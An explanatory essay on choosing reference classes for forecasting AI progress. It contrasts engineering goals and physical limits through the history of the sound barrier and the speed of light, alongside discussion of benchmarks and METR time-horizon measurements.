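# Choosing Reference Classes for AI Progress: Engineering Goals and Physical Limits

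## How forecasters use classes of past cases

People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with older technologies. Some point to the sound barrier, which a piloted aircraft first passed in 1947, or to the moon landing of 1969, and infer that money and engineering will carry AI to whatever level its developers aim for. Others point to the speed of light, which no engine can exceed. Both groups are asking whether a given level of AI capability is like a target that engineers will reach or a limit that physics sets.

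The level most often in dispute is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work, across a wide range of domains, at least as well as people. There is no record of past AGI projects, so forecasters who want to use history have to draw on other fields. The disciplined way to do this is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster chooses a set of past cases they judge similar to the new one, called a reference class, and predicts the new case from the distribution of outcomes in that set.

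### Correcting a plan by the record of similar plans

The method grew out of research on how experts guess. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. They argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is thin and good statistics are available.

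Planners tend to underestimate how long a project will take because they consider possible delays one at a time. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but with ten independent ones at 5% apiece, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky called such underestimates the planning fallacy and advised planners to ask how long similar projects usually take. Forecasters now call judging a case by the record of similar cases the outside view, and judging it by its own details and causes the inside view.

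Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from that stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story and points out that the same expert made both forecasts. The expert already knew the other teams' record when he made the first forecast but had not thought to use it.

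The 1977 procedure keeps part of the expert's intuitive forecast. Suppose an editor expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. An analyst asks how often the editor could tell in advance which of two books would sell better. If the answer is 80% of the time, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast then moves 0.6 of the way from the average to the editor's guess, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor who picks the better seller only half the time should forecast 4,000 for every book of this type. Kahneman and Tversky suggested the procedure as better practice, but nobody had yet tested it systematically.

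Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the idea into a procedure for forecasting public works. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. For roads, the class contained 172 completed projects, and 80% of them overran their planned cost by 32% or less. So if the planners of a £100 million motorway will accept only a one-in-five risk of going over budget, they should budget £132 million, or £115 million if they will accept an even chance.

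In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million, and a reserve brought the total to about £320 million. Arup multiplied the base cost by 1.57, the factor for a one-in-five risk, and got £400 million. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices, according to Surf Wiki's *Reference class forecasting*. The outside view had moved the estimate in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Arup had warned that its figure was probably low, because the factors applied to projects at the decision to build and the tram had not reached that stage.

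The method suits motorways and trams because there are many of them and the next one resembles the last. Kahneman and Tversky called some other forecasts "essentially unique" because they lacked relevant past outcomes, such as forecasts of the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. Forecasts about AGI look more like these. Flyvbjerg also granted that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that it is hard to choose a class for unfamiliar technologies. A comparison of AI with the moon landing alone is strictly an analogy, because a single case doesn't provide a distribution of outcomes.

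Kahneman and Tversky suggested a partial remedy, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of two development projects in different technologies may be unrelated, but a forecaster can compare the percentages by which the projects exceeded their budgets. Similarly, a forecaster who finds no past case like AI can ask how often engineers of any kind reached the goals they announced.

### One case, several classes

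Even with good data, forecasters must judge which class a case belongs to. Guided buses are an example. A kerb or a rail steers a guided bus along its own lane. In the scheme that Flyvbjerg helped draw up for the UK Department for Transport, guided buses on wheels counted as roads and those on tracks counted as rail. Suppose a city plans a line with features of both and adds a reserve of 40% to the estimated cost. The chance of exceeding even the enlarged budget is about 50% if the planners class the line as rail, but between 10% and 20% if they class the same line as a road.

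The English logician John Venn posed what philosophers call the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. The blog post *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints the passage. Venn took the statistic that eight in ten men aged fifty will live eleven more years, and asked how anyone can apply it to one man, John Smith, aged fifty. Smith belongs to the series of men the statistic describes, but if he is also a coal miner, he belongs to another series, in which fewer may survive.

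In 1949, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrow classes contain few cases. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer predicting whether a customer, Alice, will die within a year. No one else is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her. There are many ways to choose them, and these yield different death rates. In the paper's formal version, the reference class problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other.

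Roth and Tolbert also found a solution, but it works only for people who make many predictions. If two statistical models disagree about a large number of customers, those customers form a new class, and what happens to them will show that at least one of the models is wrong. An insurer can run that check, but a forecaster of AGI cannot, because AGI will arrive at most once. If one person classes AI with aircraft and another classes it with perpetual motion machines, counting outcomes will not settle their disagreement in time to be useful, so they have to argue about which similarities matter.

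### Three kinds of obstacle, three questions

Whether two cases are similar depends partly on what stands in the way of progress. An engineering goal is a target that known physics permits and that depends on design, money and time, as a crewed moon landing did in 1961. A physical limit follows from well-tested laws of physics and holds whatever the design, as the speed of light does for spacecraft. A practical limit stops progress short of any physical limit because of cost, demand, regulation or the design in use. For example, airliners fly slower today than Concorde did, although physics permits the higher speed. Practical and physical limits can look the same on a graph because both flatten the curve, but a new design or a bigger budget can lift only a practical limit.

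Forecasters also bring three different questions to these comparisons: whether a capability is possible, when it will come, and how far progress can go.

A single fact can settle whether a capability is possible. It may be a law of physics that forbids the capability, or an existence proof, meaning something that already does what is said to be impossible. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, uses the human brain as an existence proof. Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. A neural network with that much computing power, a lifetime's worth of training and a good enough learning algorithm should therefore be able to do any cognitive task that people can do. On this argument, human-level performance at cognitive tasks is an engineering goal, but the argument doesn't show how much better than people a machine could be.

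The existence proof is solid, but the rest of Erdil's argument shows that predicting when developers will succeed is much harder. He supposed that AI is missing a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumed that finding it will take somewhere between the computation already spent on AI and 10^45 operations, his ceiling for what evolution could have used, with every factor of ten in between equally likely. If cumulative computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is about 20%. He halved that to allow for errors in the model, then added that the true figure should be well above 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The predicted date depends on his assumption about how the search will go, and a different assumption would move it by decades.

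Forecasts also depend on how the target is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Automation requires laboratories to build the machines and companies to buy and install them, so practical limits probably account for some of the 69-year gap. However, the same researchers' answers also shifted by ten to fifteen years with the wording of the question.

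The remaining question is how far AI could progress, as distinct from how fast. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) treats the two separately, asking how much more capable than people AI could become and how easily it could get there. Forecasters can express the room for improvement as headroom, the ratio between a physical limit and present performance. A machine that runs at a thousandth of the limit has a headroom of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Calculating headroom requires the limit and the performance in the same units, and this requirement begins to weaken the comparison between AI capability and speed.

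### The units of AI progress

The speed of a train and a rocket can be measured in the same unit, and physics gives the maximum speed in that unit. Forecasters track AI progress through benchmark scores, time horizons and effective compute, but none of these measures has both a unit that means the same thing across different systems and a known physical maximum.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, so it cannot pass 100%. When scores flatten near the top, the most likely reason is that the test has no harder tasks left. Leading benchmarks often reach that point within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. A score of 60% on one benchmark also does not mean the same as 60% on another. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with a statistical index that puts many benchmarks on one scale, but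 Nguyen and Fithian (2026) observe in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, wanted a unit that people could picture. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They timed skilled professionals on 170 tasks, mostly in software, from picking out a shell script among four file names (3 seconds) to making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster (8 hours). Then they set AI agents to the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

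$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the agent completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, *h* is about 4 minutes. If forecasters require 80% success instead, the horizons are four to six times shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours, which are often misread, measure how hard a task is for people, and that an agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

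The length of a task in hours depends on whose hours are counted. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software repairs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in all the variations tried there, so the pace of growth is better supported than the level.

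Tenfold gains in time horizon also vary in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. And no law of physics sets a maximum time horizon.

Effective compute is the measure of AI progress closest to a physical quantity. "Compute" means computing resources, which researchers count in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a program. According to Erdil, training runs for the most advanced models passed 10^24 operations in about 2023. Effective compute adjusts this count for the software's efficiency. If an old training method needs twice as many operations as a new one to reach the same benchmark score, a run with the new method has twice the effective compute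 of an equally large run with the old one. The size of the adjustment therefore depends on the benchmark. Effective compute also measures only the resources developers put in, so forecasters still have to work out what a model trained with them will be able to do.

As of late 2026, AI capabilities have become difficult to measure. In May, METR put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. They do less well on tasks where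 no program can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

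## The sound barrier

Aircraft designers in the 1930s and 1940s also had trouble measuring what they most wanted to know, because wind tunnels stopped giving usable readings a little below the speed of sound, where fast aircraft had begun to lose lift and control. Newspapers called the problem a "sound barrier", and many people believed that no aircraft could pass it. On 14 October 1947, the American test pilot Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in a small rocket plane, the Bell X-1.

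### Where the idea came from

Engineers describe speeds in this range by the Mach number, *M*, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound in the surrounding air. Mach 1 is about 760 miles per hour at sea level and about 660 in the colder air above 40,000 feet.

The trouble first appeared on propellers. In the First World War few aircraft flew faster than 125 miles per hour, but the tips of their propellers sometimes moved faster than sound. In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales, who worked for the US Army in Ohio, built a wind tunnel to study the effect. At about 350 miles per hour, one of their wing sections abruptly lost lift and drag rose steeply. Thinner sections kept their lift up to higher speeds. Anderson's *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier* describes the search for the cause over the next sixteen years, most of it funded by the National Advisory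 Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government agency that later became NASA.

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so it can reach Mach 1 there while the aircraft is flying well below that speed. The pocket of supersonic air ends in a shock wave, a layer thinner than paper across which the pressure jumps. The jump makes the air next to the wing break away from it, and the wing loses lift and gains drag. In 1934 John Stack and Eastman Jacobs, at the NACA's Langley laboratory in Virginia, made these shock waves visible for the first time. Langley's leading theorist, Theodore Theodorsen, dismissed them as an optical illusion because the air entering the wind tunnel was slower than sound.

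The British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton thought he had started the talk of a barrier by accident. In 1935, while explaining his experiments to a journalist, he pointed to a graph of a wing's drag, which he said "shoots up like a barrier against higher speed". The next morning the leading British newspapers wrote about "the sound barrier". Hilton did not publish this account until 1966, and others may have used the phrase before him. Anderson repeats the story and adds that most engineers "knew differently", although they were unsure how far drag would climb.

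Within a few years the effect was killing pilots. In November 1941 Lockheed test pilot Ralph Virden could not pull a P-38 fighter out of a high-speed dive. Other P-38 pilots found that the controls seemed to lock and the nose dropped further. A wing normally deflects air down onto the tail behind it. Stack worked out that when shock waves cut the wing's lift, the air reached the tail at a different angle and pushed it up, tipping the aircraft into a steeper dive. He recommended a flap under the wing to maintain its lift at those speeds, and it worked.

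Wind tunnels were little help above about Mach 0.8, because they choked. A model narrows the channel, and the air has to speed up to get past. Once the air beside the model reaches Mach 1, a stronger fan cannot make the air upstream go any faster. Becker (1980), in *The High-Speed Frontier*, a history by an engineer who worked at Langley at the time, explains that the choking speed depended almost entirely on how much of the channel the model filled. For air, the relation is

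$$\frac{A}{A^*} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\frac{1 + 0.2M^2}{1.2}\right)^3$$

Here *A* is the cross-section of the empty channel, *A\** is the area left open around the model, and *M* is the highest Mach number the tunnel can reach. At Mach 0.8 the ratio *A*/*A\** is 1.038, so a model that fills less than 4% of the channel can choke it. Reaching Mach 0.95 requires a model that fills only 0.2% of the channel. In 1940 engineers had no usable tunnel data between about Mach 0.8 and 1.2.

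### The Prandtl–Glauert factor

The best-known formula for fast airflow also seemed to point to a wall at Mach 1. Ludwig Prandtl in Germany and Hermann Glauert in Britain derived it independently in the 1920s. It corrects the pressures on a thin wing for the fact that fast-moving air changes density:

$$C_p = \frac{C_{p,0}}{\sqrt{1 - M^2}}$$

The pressure coefficient, *C<sub>p</sub>*, is the difference between the pressure at a point on the wing and the pressure of the surrounding air, divided by half the air's density times the speed squared. *C<sub>p,0</sub>* is its value at low speed. Lift comes from adding up these pressure differences, so the lift coefficient grows by the same factor.

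| Mach number, *M* | Prandtl–Glauert factor, 1/√(1−*M*²) |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |

The formula is not a full description of air. Its factor is infinite at *M* = 1, which would mean that the forces on a wing grow without bound as it nears the speed of sound. The factor also does not apply to drag. For a wing section in frictionless air below Mach 1, the underlying theory gives zero drag because the pressures pushing the wing back and forward cancel out, so multiplying the drag by 7.09 still gives zero. The steep curve that Hilton showed the journalist came from experiments.

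The infinity comes from a simplification. Prandtl and Glauert assumed that a thin wing disturbs the air only slightly, so they dropped every term in which one small disturbance multiplies another. That leaves

$$(1 - M^2)\,\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial y^2} = 0$$

where *x* runs along the flow, *y* runs across it, and the slope of *φ* in either direction is the extra velocity that the wing gives the air in that direction. Stretching the *x*-axis by 1/√(1−*M*²) turns this into the equation for slow air, which is how the factor arises.

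The most important dropped term would have changed the bracket from 1 − *M*² to roughly 1 − *M*² − 2.4*M*²(*u*/*V*), where *u*/*V* is the extra speed along the flow as a fraction of the flight speed. Suppose the wing speeds the air up by 5%. At Mach 0.5 the dropped term is only 0.03, compared with 0.75 for the part they kept, so leaving it out makes little difference. At Mach 0.95 the dropped term is 0.108, which is larger than the 0.098 they kept. At Mach 1 the simplified bracket is zero, so it can't balance the rest of the equation. Restoring the dropped term keeps the pressures finite but makes the equation nonlinear. Anderson writes that such equations could not be solved until the 1970s, when engineers could use supercomputers.

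By 1933, Stack had found by experiment that the formula was accurate enough for most purposes, but only below the speed at which the flow broke down. For a wing whose thickness was 12% of its width from front to back, which was average in 1945, the breakdown began at about Mach 0.75, so even the first row of the table is outside the formula's accurate range. The Lorentz factor in relativity has the same algebraic form, but its infinity doesn't come from dropped terms.

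The measured drag coefficient has a finite peak near Mach 1. The coefficient is the drag force divided by the wing's area and by half the air's density times the square of the speed. It can exceed ten times its low-speed value near Mach 1, and it falls again above about Mach 1.2. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission attributes the fall to the airflow becoming steadier once it is fully supersonic. The drag force may keep rising, because it also depends on the square of the speed. To fly faster than sound, an aircraft needed enough thrust to overcome the increased drag near Mach 1.

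### What had already gone faster than sound

Bullets had been passing Mach 1 for decades. In 1887 the physicist Ernst Mach presented a photograph of a bullet in flight with its shock waves. Artillery researchers had measured the drag of shells above Mach 1, so by 1939 engineers knew the whole drag curve except near the speed of sound itself. Germany's V-2 rocket first exceeded Mach 1 in October 1942, and later ones reached Mach 4.

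These were existence proofs for only part of what aircraft designers wanted to do, since a shell needs neither wings nor a pilot. According to ETHW's *Inception of the Experimental Research Airplane Program*, a first-hand account on an engineering history site, engineers in 1943 still did not know whether a crewed supersonic aircraft would hold together, whether a pilot could control it, or whether any engine was powerful enough.

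It is hard to establish how many experts believed in an absolute barrier. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Mach 1 Assaulting the Barrier*, Wolko, an engineer who worked on the X-1's successor, the X-2, says he doubts any serious engineer did. He may be oversimplifying, because the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán remembered designers in about 1941 as "rather frantic" and inclined to think that aerodynamic theory had failed. A list of open questions for 1943 also includes whether there was a barrier at all. Most specialists probably thought supersonic flight was possible in principle but did not know how much thrust it would take or whether the pilot would survive.

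They had good reason to doubt that the aircraft of their day could break the sound barrier. According to Becker, a piston engine and propeller had no realistic prospect of producing the necessary power in 1940, and he considers this a larger part of the barrier than the unknown aerodynamics. In the terms used for AI, the propeller imposed a practical limit, which engineers could lift by changing the engine. Engineers in Britain and Germany had already begun to build jets. Corneliussen notes in *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture* that the American aeronautical establishment had thought jets infeasible in the 1930s.

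### How the X-1 passed Mach 1

The X-1's sponsors disagreed about what it was for. The NACA wanted a jet that would collect data between Mach 0.8 and Mach 1. The Army wanted to show that an aircraft could fly past Mach 1, which at the time required a rocket. Langley's chief test pilot vowed that none of the NACA's pilots would fly an aircraft powered by "a damned firecracker". The Army was paying, so the X-1 got a rocket engine. In an early version of the design, propellant made up almost two-thirds of the take-off weight. Bell later switched to a less energetic rocket system and decided to have a B-29 bomber carry the aircraft up and drop it.

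Two groups also disagreed about how thick the wings should be, according to *Selected Examples of NACA/NASA Supersonic Flight Research* (Saltzman and Ayers, 1995). One group wanted a thickness of 12%, so that shock waves would form early and the instruments could record them. The other wanted 5%, to keep the shocks weak. They compromised on 8% for the first aircraft and 10% for the second, and the aircraft with the thinner wings went supersonic first.

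The NACA also insisted on a tail that could move as a whole. On most aircraft of the time, the pilot raised or lowered the nose with the elevator, a hinged flap at the back of a fixed tail surface. On the X-1, the pilot could also tilt the entire surface, using motors driven by compressed nitrogen. Saltzman and Ayers report that at Mach 1 the elevator was only a twentieth as effective as the whole tail. Without the movable tail, the rocket might have got the X-1 to Mach 1 but left Yeager with very little control over it.

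The B-29 released the X-1, and Yeager lit the engine and climbed. At 43,000 feet, the needle on his Mach meter reached 1.02, paused, then jumped to 1.06, or about 700 miles per hour. The aircraft stayed above Mach 1 for 20.5 seconds, and the flight was smooth.

The histories disagree about how far he was flying beyond the wind-tunnel data. Anderson writes that there were no data beyond Mach 0.85. Becker, who designed some of the equipment, describes a narrower gap. Langley had put a more powerful drive into one of its tunnels. Engineers there used very small models and new ways of mounting them, and had tested a model of the X-1 up to about Mach 0.92 before its first high-speed flights. The range that tunnels could not reach had shrunk to roughly Mach 0.95 to 1.1.

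Langley had stopgap methods for that range. Robert Gilruth fixed small test wings to the upper surface of a fighter's wing. When the fighter dived, the air over its wing went supersonic even though the plane did not, which gave him continuous readings from below Mach 1 to about Mach 1.3. Other teams dropped instrumented models from bombers or fired them on rockets. The methods sometimes disagreed badly, even about trends, but Gilruth's curves through Mach 1 looked much as engineers expected. Becker's account seems more reliable on this point because it identifies the tests. If he is right, engineers had much of the missing data before Yeager's flight, which mainly confirmed it.

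### From one flight to working aircraft

The X-1 carried fuel for only a few minutes, but the military wanted supersonic jets. At the end of the 1940s, manufacturers could not design one. According to Wallace's *The Whitcomb Area Rule*, model tests indicated that even their best proposals had too little thrust to overcome the drag near Mach 1.

Engineers first needed a wind tunnel that worked at Mach 1. Ray Wright, a physicist at Langley, calculated that long slots in the walls, opening about 12% of the circumference, would cancel the effect of the model's bulk on the flow. In early 1947, a small test version passed smoothly through Mach 1 when empty. Wright and Ward report in *NACA Transonic Wind-Tunnel Test Sections* that choking did not occur in the slotted tunnel and that operators could set its speed, even above Mach 1, just by varying the power. Langley had a full-size version by 1950.

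Richard Whitcomb used that tunnel to find out where the extra drag came from. His photographs showed larger shock waves than anyone had expected. He realised that near Mach 1, drag depends on how smoothly the aircraft's total cross-section, wings and body together, grows and shrinks from nose to tail, a principle known as the area rule. The total increases suddenly where the wings join, so he narrowed the body there. In tunnel tests, this cut the rise in drag near the speed of sound by 60%, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Richard Whitcomb's Triple Play* credits the area rule with helping to make the F-102 fighter that entered service 25% faster than the experimental version. Over the decade after 1947, fighters reached a given Mach number about five years after the research aircraft did.

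### False walls in AI

Specialists mostly did not claim that supersonic flight was impossible, so the sound barrier is weak evidence of how often specialists are wrong when they do make such claims. People who compare AI with the sound barrier usually do so informally, mentioning Yeager to suggest that experts who see a limit to AI will also turn out to be wrong. The case is more useful as an example of how an apparent limit can come from missing measurements or from a formula applied outside its range, both of which have happened in AI.

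When the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, a better model gets almost the same score, much as a stronger fan produces the same airspeed in a choked wind tunnel. An observer could mistake the flat scores for a limit on AI. METR's measurements had a similar limitation in May 2026, when they were reliable only up to 16 hours. The lack of readings beyond a test's range is not evidence that progress has stopped or that it has continued.

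The closest match in AI to the Prandtl–Glauert factor is a set of theorems in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot perform certain simple tasks. The smallest example is switching on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The proofs were correct for the networks they covered, but Minsky and Papert also suspected that adding layers would not help, and some researchers took the book as evidence against neural networks in general. Networks with one more layer can do the task easily, and by the late 1980s researchers had a practical way to train them.

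Finding the flaw in an argument for a limit does not remove the obstacle, however. An engineer in 1940 who understood that the infinity at Mach 1 was an artefact still faced a tenfold rise in the drag coefficient and had no engine powerful enough to overcome it. Similarly, a forecaster who shows that a supposed wall in AI is only a saturated benchmark still has to estimate what the next improvement will require.

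The comparison is weakest for AI far beyond human ability. Before 1947 engineers already had bullets, shells and rockets that flew faster than sound, along with measurements of their drag. The human brain is a similar existing example for AI that matches people at cognitive tasks. No such example exists for a system far better than people at everything, so the sound barrier cannot show that one is possible.

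The case mostly shows how a trend can mislead people who are forecasting dates. Anyone who projected the speed of propeller aircraft forward from 1940 would have missed the X-1, because it depended on a different kind of engine. A new method could similarly bring AI advances earlier than forecast, but the X-1 case doesn't help a forecaster judge whether such a method is coming.

Yeager's flight in the X-1 showed that aircraft could exceed Mach 1, but not how much faster they could go. Nine days later Hugh Dryden, the NACA's director of research, told its main committee that the speed of aircraft clearly had "no upper limit". Corneliussen calls this a complete reversal of the agency's caution before the war. But physics does set a limit, at the speed of light.

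## The speed of light

Light travels through empty space at 299,792,458 metres per second, written *c*, which is nearly 900,000 times the speed of sound at sea level. Engineers got an aircraft past Mach 1 with a rocket engine and a movable tail, but no design would take a vehicle past *c*, because that limit comes from how space and time are related rather than from engines or air.

### Why more thrust does not help

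In 1905 Albert Einstein started from two assumptions: that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at a steady velocity, and that all of them measure the same speed for light in empty space. Neither assumption sets a maximum speed for anything else. Gianfelice-Wendt (2021), in *Introduction to Special Relativity*, a lecture for students of particle accelerators, derives the maximum from them. The key quantity is the Lorentz factor,

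$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where *v* is the speed of the object. It has the same form as the Prandtl–Glauert factor, with *c* in place of the speed of sound. The kinetic energy of a mass *m*, which is the energy needed to bring it from rest to speed *v*, is

$$T = (\gamma - 1)\,mc^2$$

At everyday speeds this is almost exactly equal to Newton's ½*mv*². Close to *c* the two formulas part company:

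| Speed | Newton's kinetic energy, in units of *mc*² | Einstein's kinetic energy, in units of *mc*² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of *c* | 0.125 | 0.155 |
| 90% of *c* | 0.405 | 1.29 |
| 99% of *c* | 0.490 | 6.09 |
| 99.99% of *c* | 0.500 | 69.7 |

By Newton's formula, half of *mc*² is enough to reach the speed of light. By Einstein's, no finite amount is enough.

Launching one vehicle from another doesn't overcome this limit, because speeds near *c* don't simply add. If a ship moving at 0.9*c* fires a probe forward at 0.9*c* relative to itself, the probe's speed is (0.9 + 0.9)/(1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.994*c*.

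The limit also applies to signals of any kind. Suppose one event triggers another through a signal of speed *w*. For an observer moving at speed *V* in the same direction, the time between the events is multiplied by γ(1 − *Vw*/*c*²). That factor is always positive if *w* is no greater than *c*. But if the signal travelled at 2*c*, an observer moving faster than half the speed of light would find that the effect came before its cause. This would happen however the signal was sent, so a new kind of engine would not remove the problem.

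The infinity at *c* is part of special relativity itself, not the result of an approximation like the one in the Prandtl–Glauert factor, so only experiments could show whether it was real.

### The electrons that stopped speeding up

Physicists had tested special relativity on fast electrons since the early 1900s, mostly by measuring how far electric and magnetic fields bent their paths. William Bertozzi, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured the speed of electrons directly. His 1962 film of the experiment, *The Ultimate Speed*, is in Jefferson Lab's *Science Series Video Archive*, and he published the results in 1964.

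Bertozzi accelerated electrons to five energies between 0.5 and 15 million electronvolts (MeV) and timed them over 8.4 metres, at the end of which they hit an aluminium disc. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a potential difference of one volt. For an electron, *mc*² is 0.511 MeV, so Newton's formula gives a speed at 15 MeV of

$$\frac{v}{c} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 15}{0.511}} \approx 7.7$$

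Einstein's formula gives γ = 1 + 15/0.511 ≈ 30.4, and therefore

$$\frac{v}{c} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{30.4^2}} \approx 0.9995$$

At 7.7 times the speed of light, the electrons would have covered the distance in under 4 nanoseconds. Within measurement error, they took 28 nanoseconds, the same as light. Newton's formula predicts a 5.5-fold increase in speed between the lowest energy and the highest. The actual increase was 15%, according to a textbook by A. P. French quoted in *Special Relativity Theory and Cellular Automata*.

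Bertozzi checked the electrons' energy separately by measuring how much they heated the disc. If the accelerator had been failing to push electrons that were already moving fast, the flat speeds would have been a practical limit of the machine. He made this check in two of the five runs, according to Genesee Community College's *Experiment 5*, a worksheet for students who watch the film. The heat matched the expected energy to within about 10%, so the electrons were receiving the energy but hardly gaining any speed.

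Accelerators have since reached much higher energies. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, has brought protons to 6.8 trillion electronvolts, at which they travel about 3 metres per second slower than light. Doubling their energy would add about 2 metres per second to their speed.

Physicists at the SLAC laboratory in California compared the speeds of high-energy electrons and light over about a kilometre and found no difference to within 2 parts in 10 million, as *The Space-Time Lorentz Transformation* reports. Others studied electrons in dysprosium atoms as the Earth turned and found that the electrons' maximum speed was the same in all directions to within 17 nanometres per second, according to Live Science's *Einstein's Cosmic Speed Limit Still Reigns, for Now*.

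The strictest test with neutrinos, very light particles that rarely interact with matter, comes from one that reached a detector in the Mediterranean in February 2023. Its energy was about 220 million billion electronvolts, the highest recorded for a neutrino. Adriani, Aiello and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity* that a neutrino moving faster than light would quickly lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons, and so could not have arrived with this much. If the neutrino came from outside the Milky Way, as seems likely, it exceeded *c* by at most 2 parts in 10^22. The calculation assumes that electrons obey the limit, which other experiments have tested. A review from October 2026, *KM3-230213A* (2026), still lists this as the strictest result for neutrinos. No measurement can show that the limit is exact, and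 some theories of quantum gravity allow tiny violations, but nobody has observed one.

### Stine's curve

G. Harry Stine, an engineer who had worked on rockets and also wrote science fiction, used the history of transport to forecast almost unlimited speed. His article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" appeared in the magazine *Analog* in May 1961, and Judith Merril reprinted an excerpt in an anthology as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*.

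Stine plotted the top speed of human transport against time. People could ride horses at about 30 miles per hour in 2000 BC, a train reached 128 in 1905, and aircraft reached 500 in the late 1930s and Mach 1 in 1947. He saw that each type of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off at a practical limit, but that a new type always took over, so the combined curve kept getting steeper, even on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. Stine extended the curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He thought this might be too cautious. People who retell the story often say he predicted faster-than-light travel by that year, which near-infinite speeds would imply.

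The method had worked before. According to Stine, US Air Force officers drew the curve in 1953 and predicted that a vehicle would reach orbital speed in late 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. But in 1982 the record for a crewed vehicle was still the 24,800 miles per hour that Apollo 10 had reached in 1969, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light.

Nothing in Stine's data on vehicle speeds could have shown him that *c* is a limit. At orbital speed, about 17,500 miles per hour, Einstein's formula gives a kinetic energy only 5 parts in 10 billion higher than Newton's, so relativity had not slowed any vehicle by an amount that would show on a graph. The data did not determine the shape of the curve either. An exponential drawn through the 1905 train and a crewed orbit in 1961 doubles every eight years and reaches *c* in about 2081, a century later than Stine's curve, and both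 curves continue past it.

The evidence for the limit came from electrons, which a reference class of vehicles would not include. That evidence was available decades before Stine wrote, and other forecasters took it into account. In 1952 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein also drew a steepening curve of human achievement, but he listed faster-than-light travel among the things not to expect by 2000, according to the magazine Black Gate.

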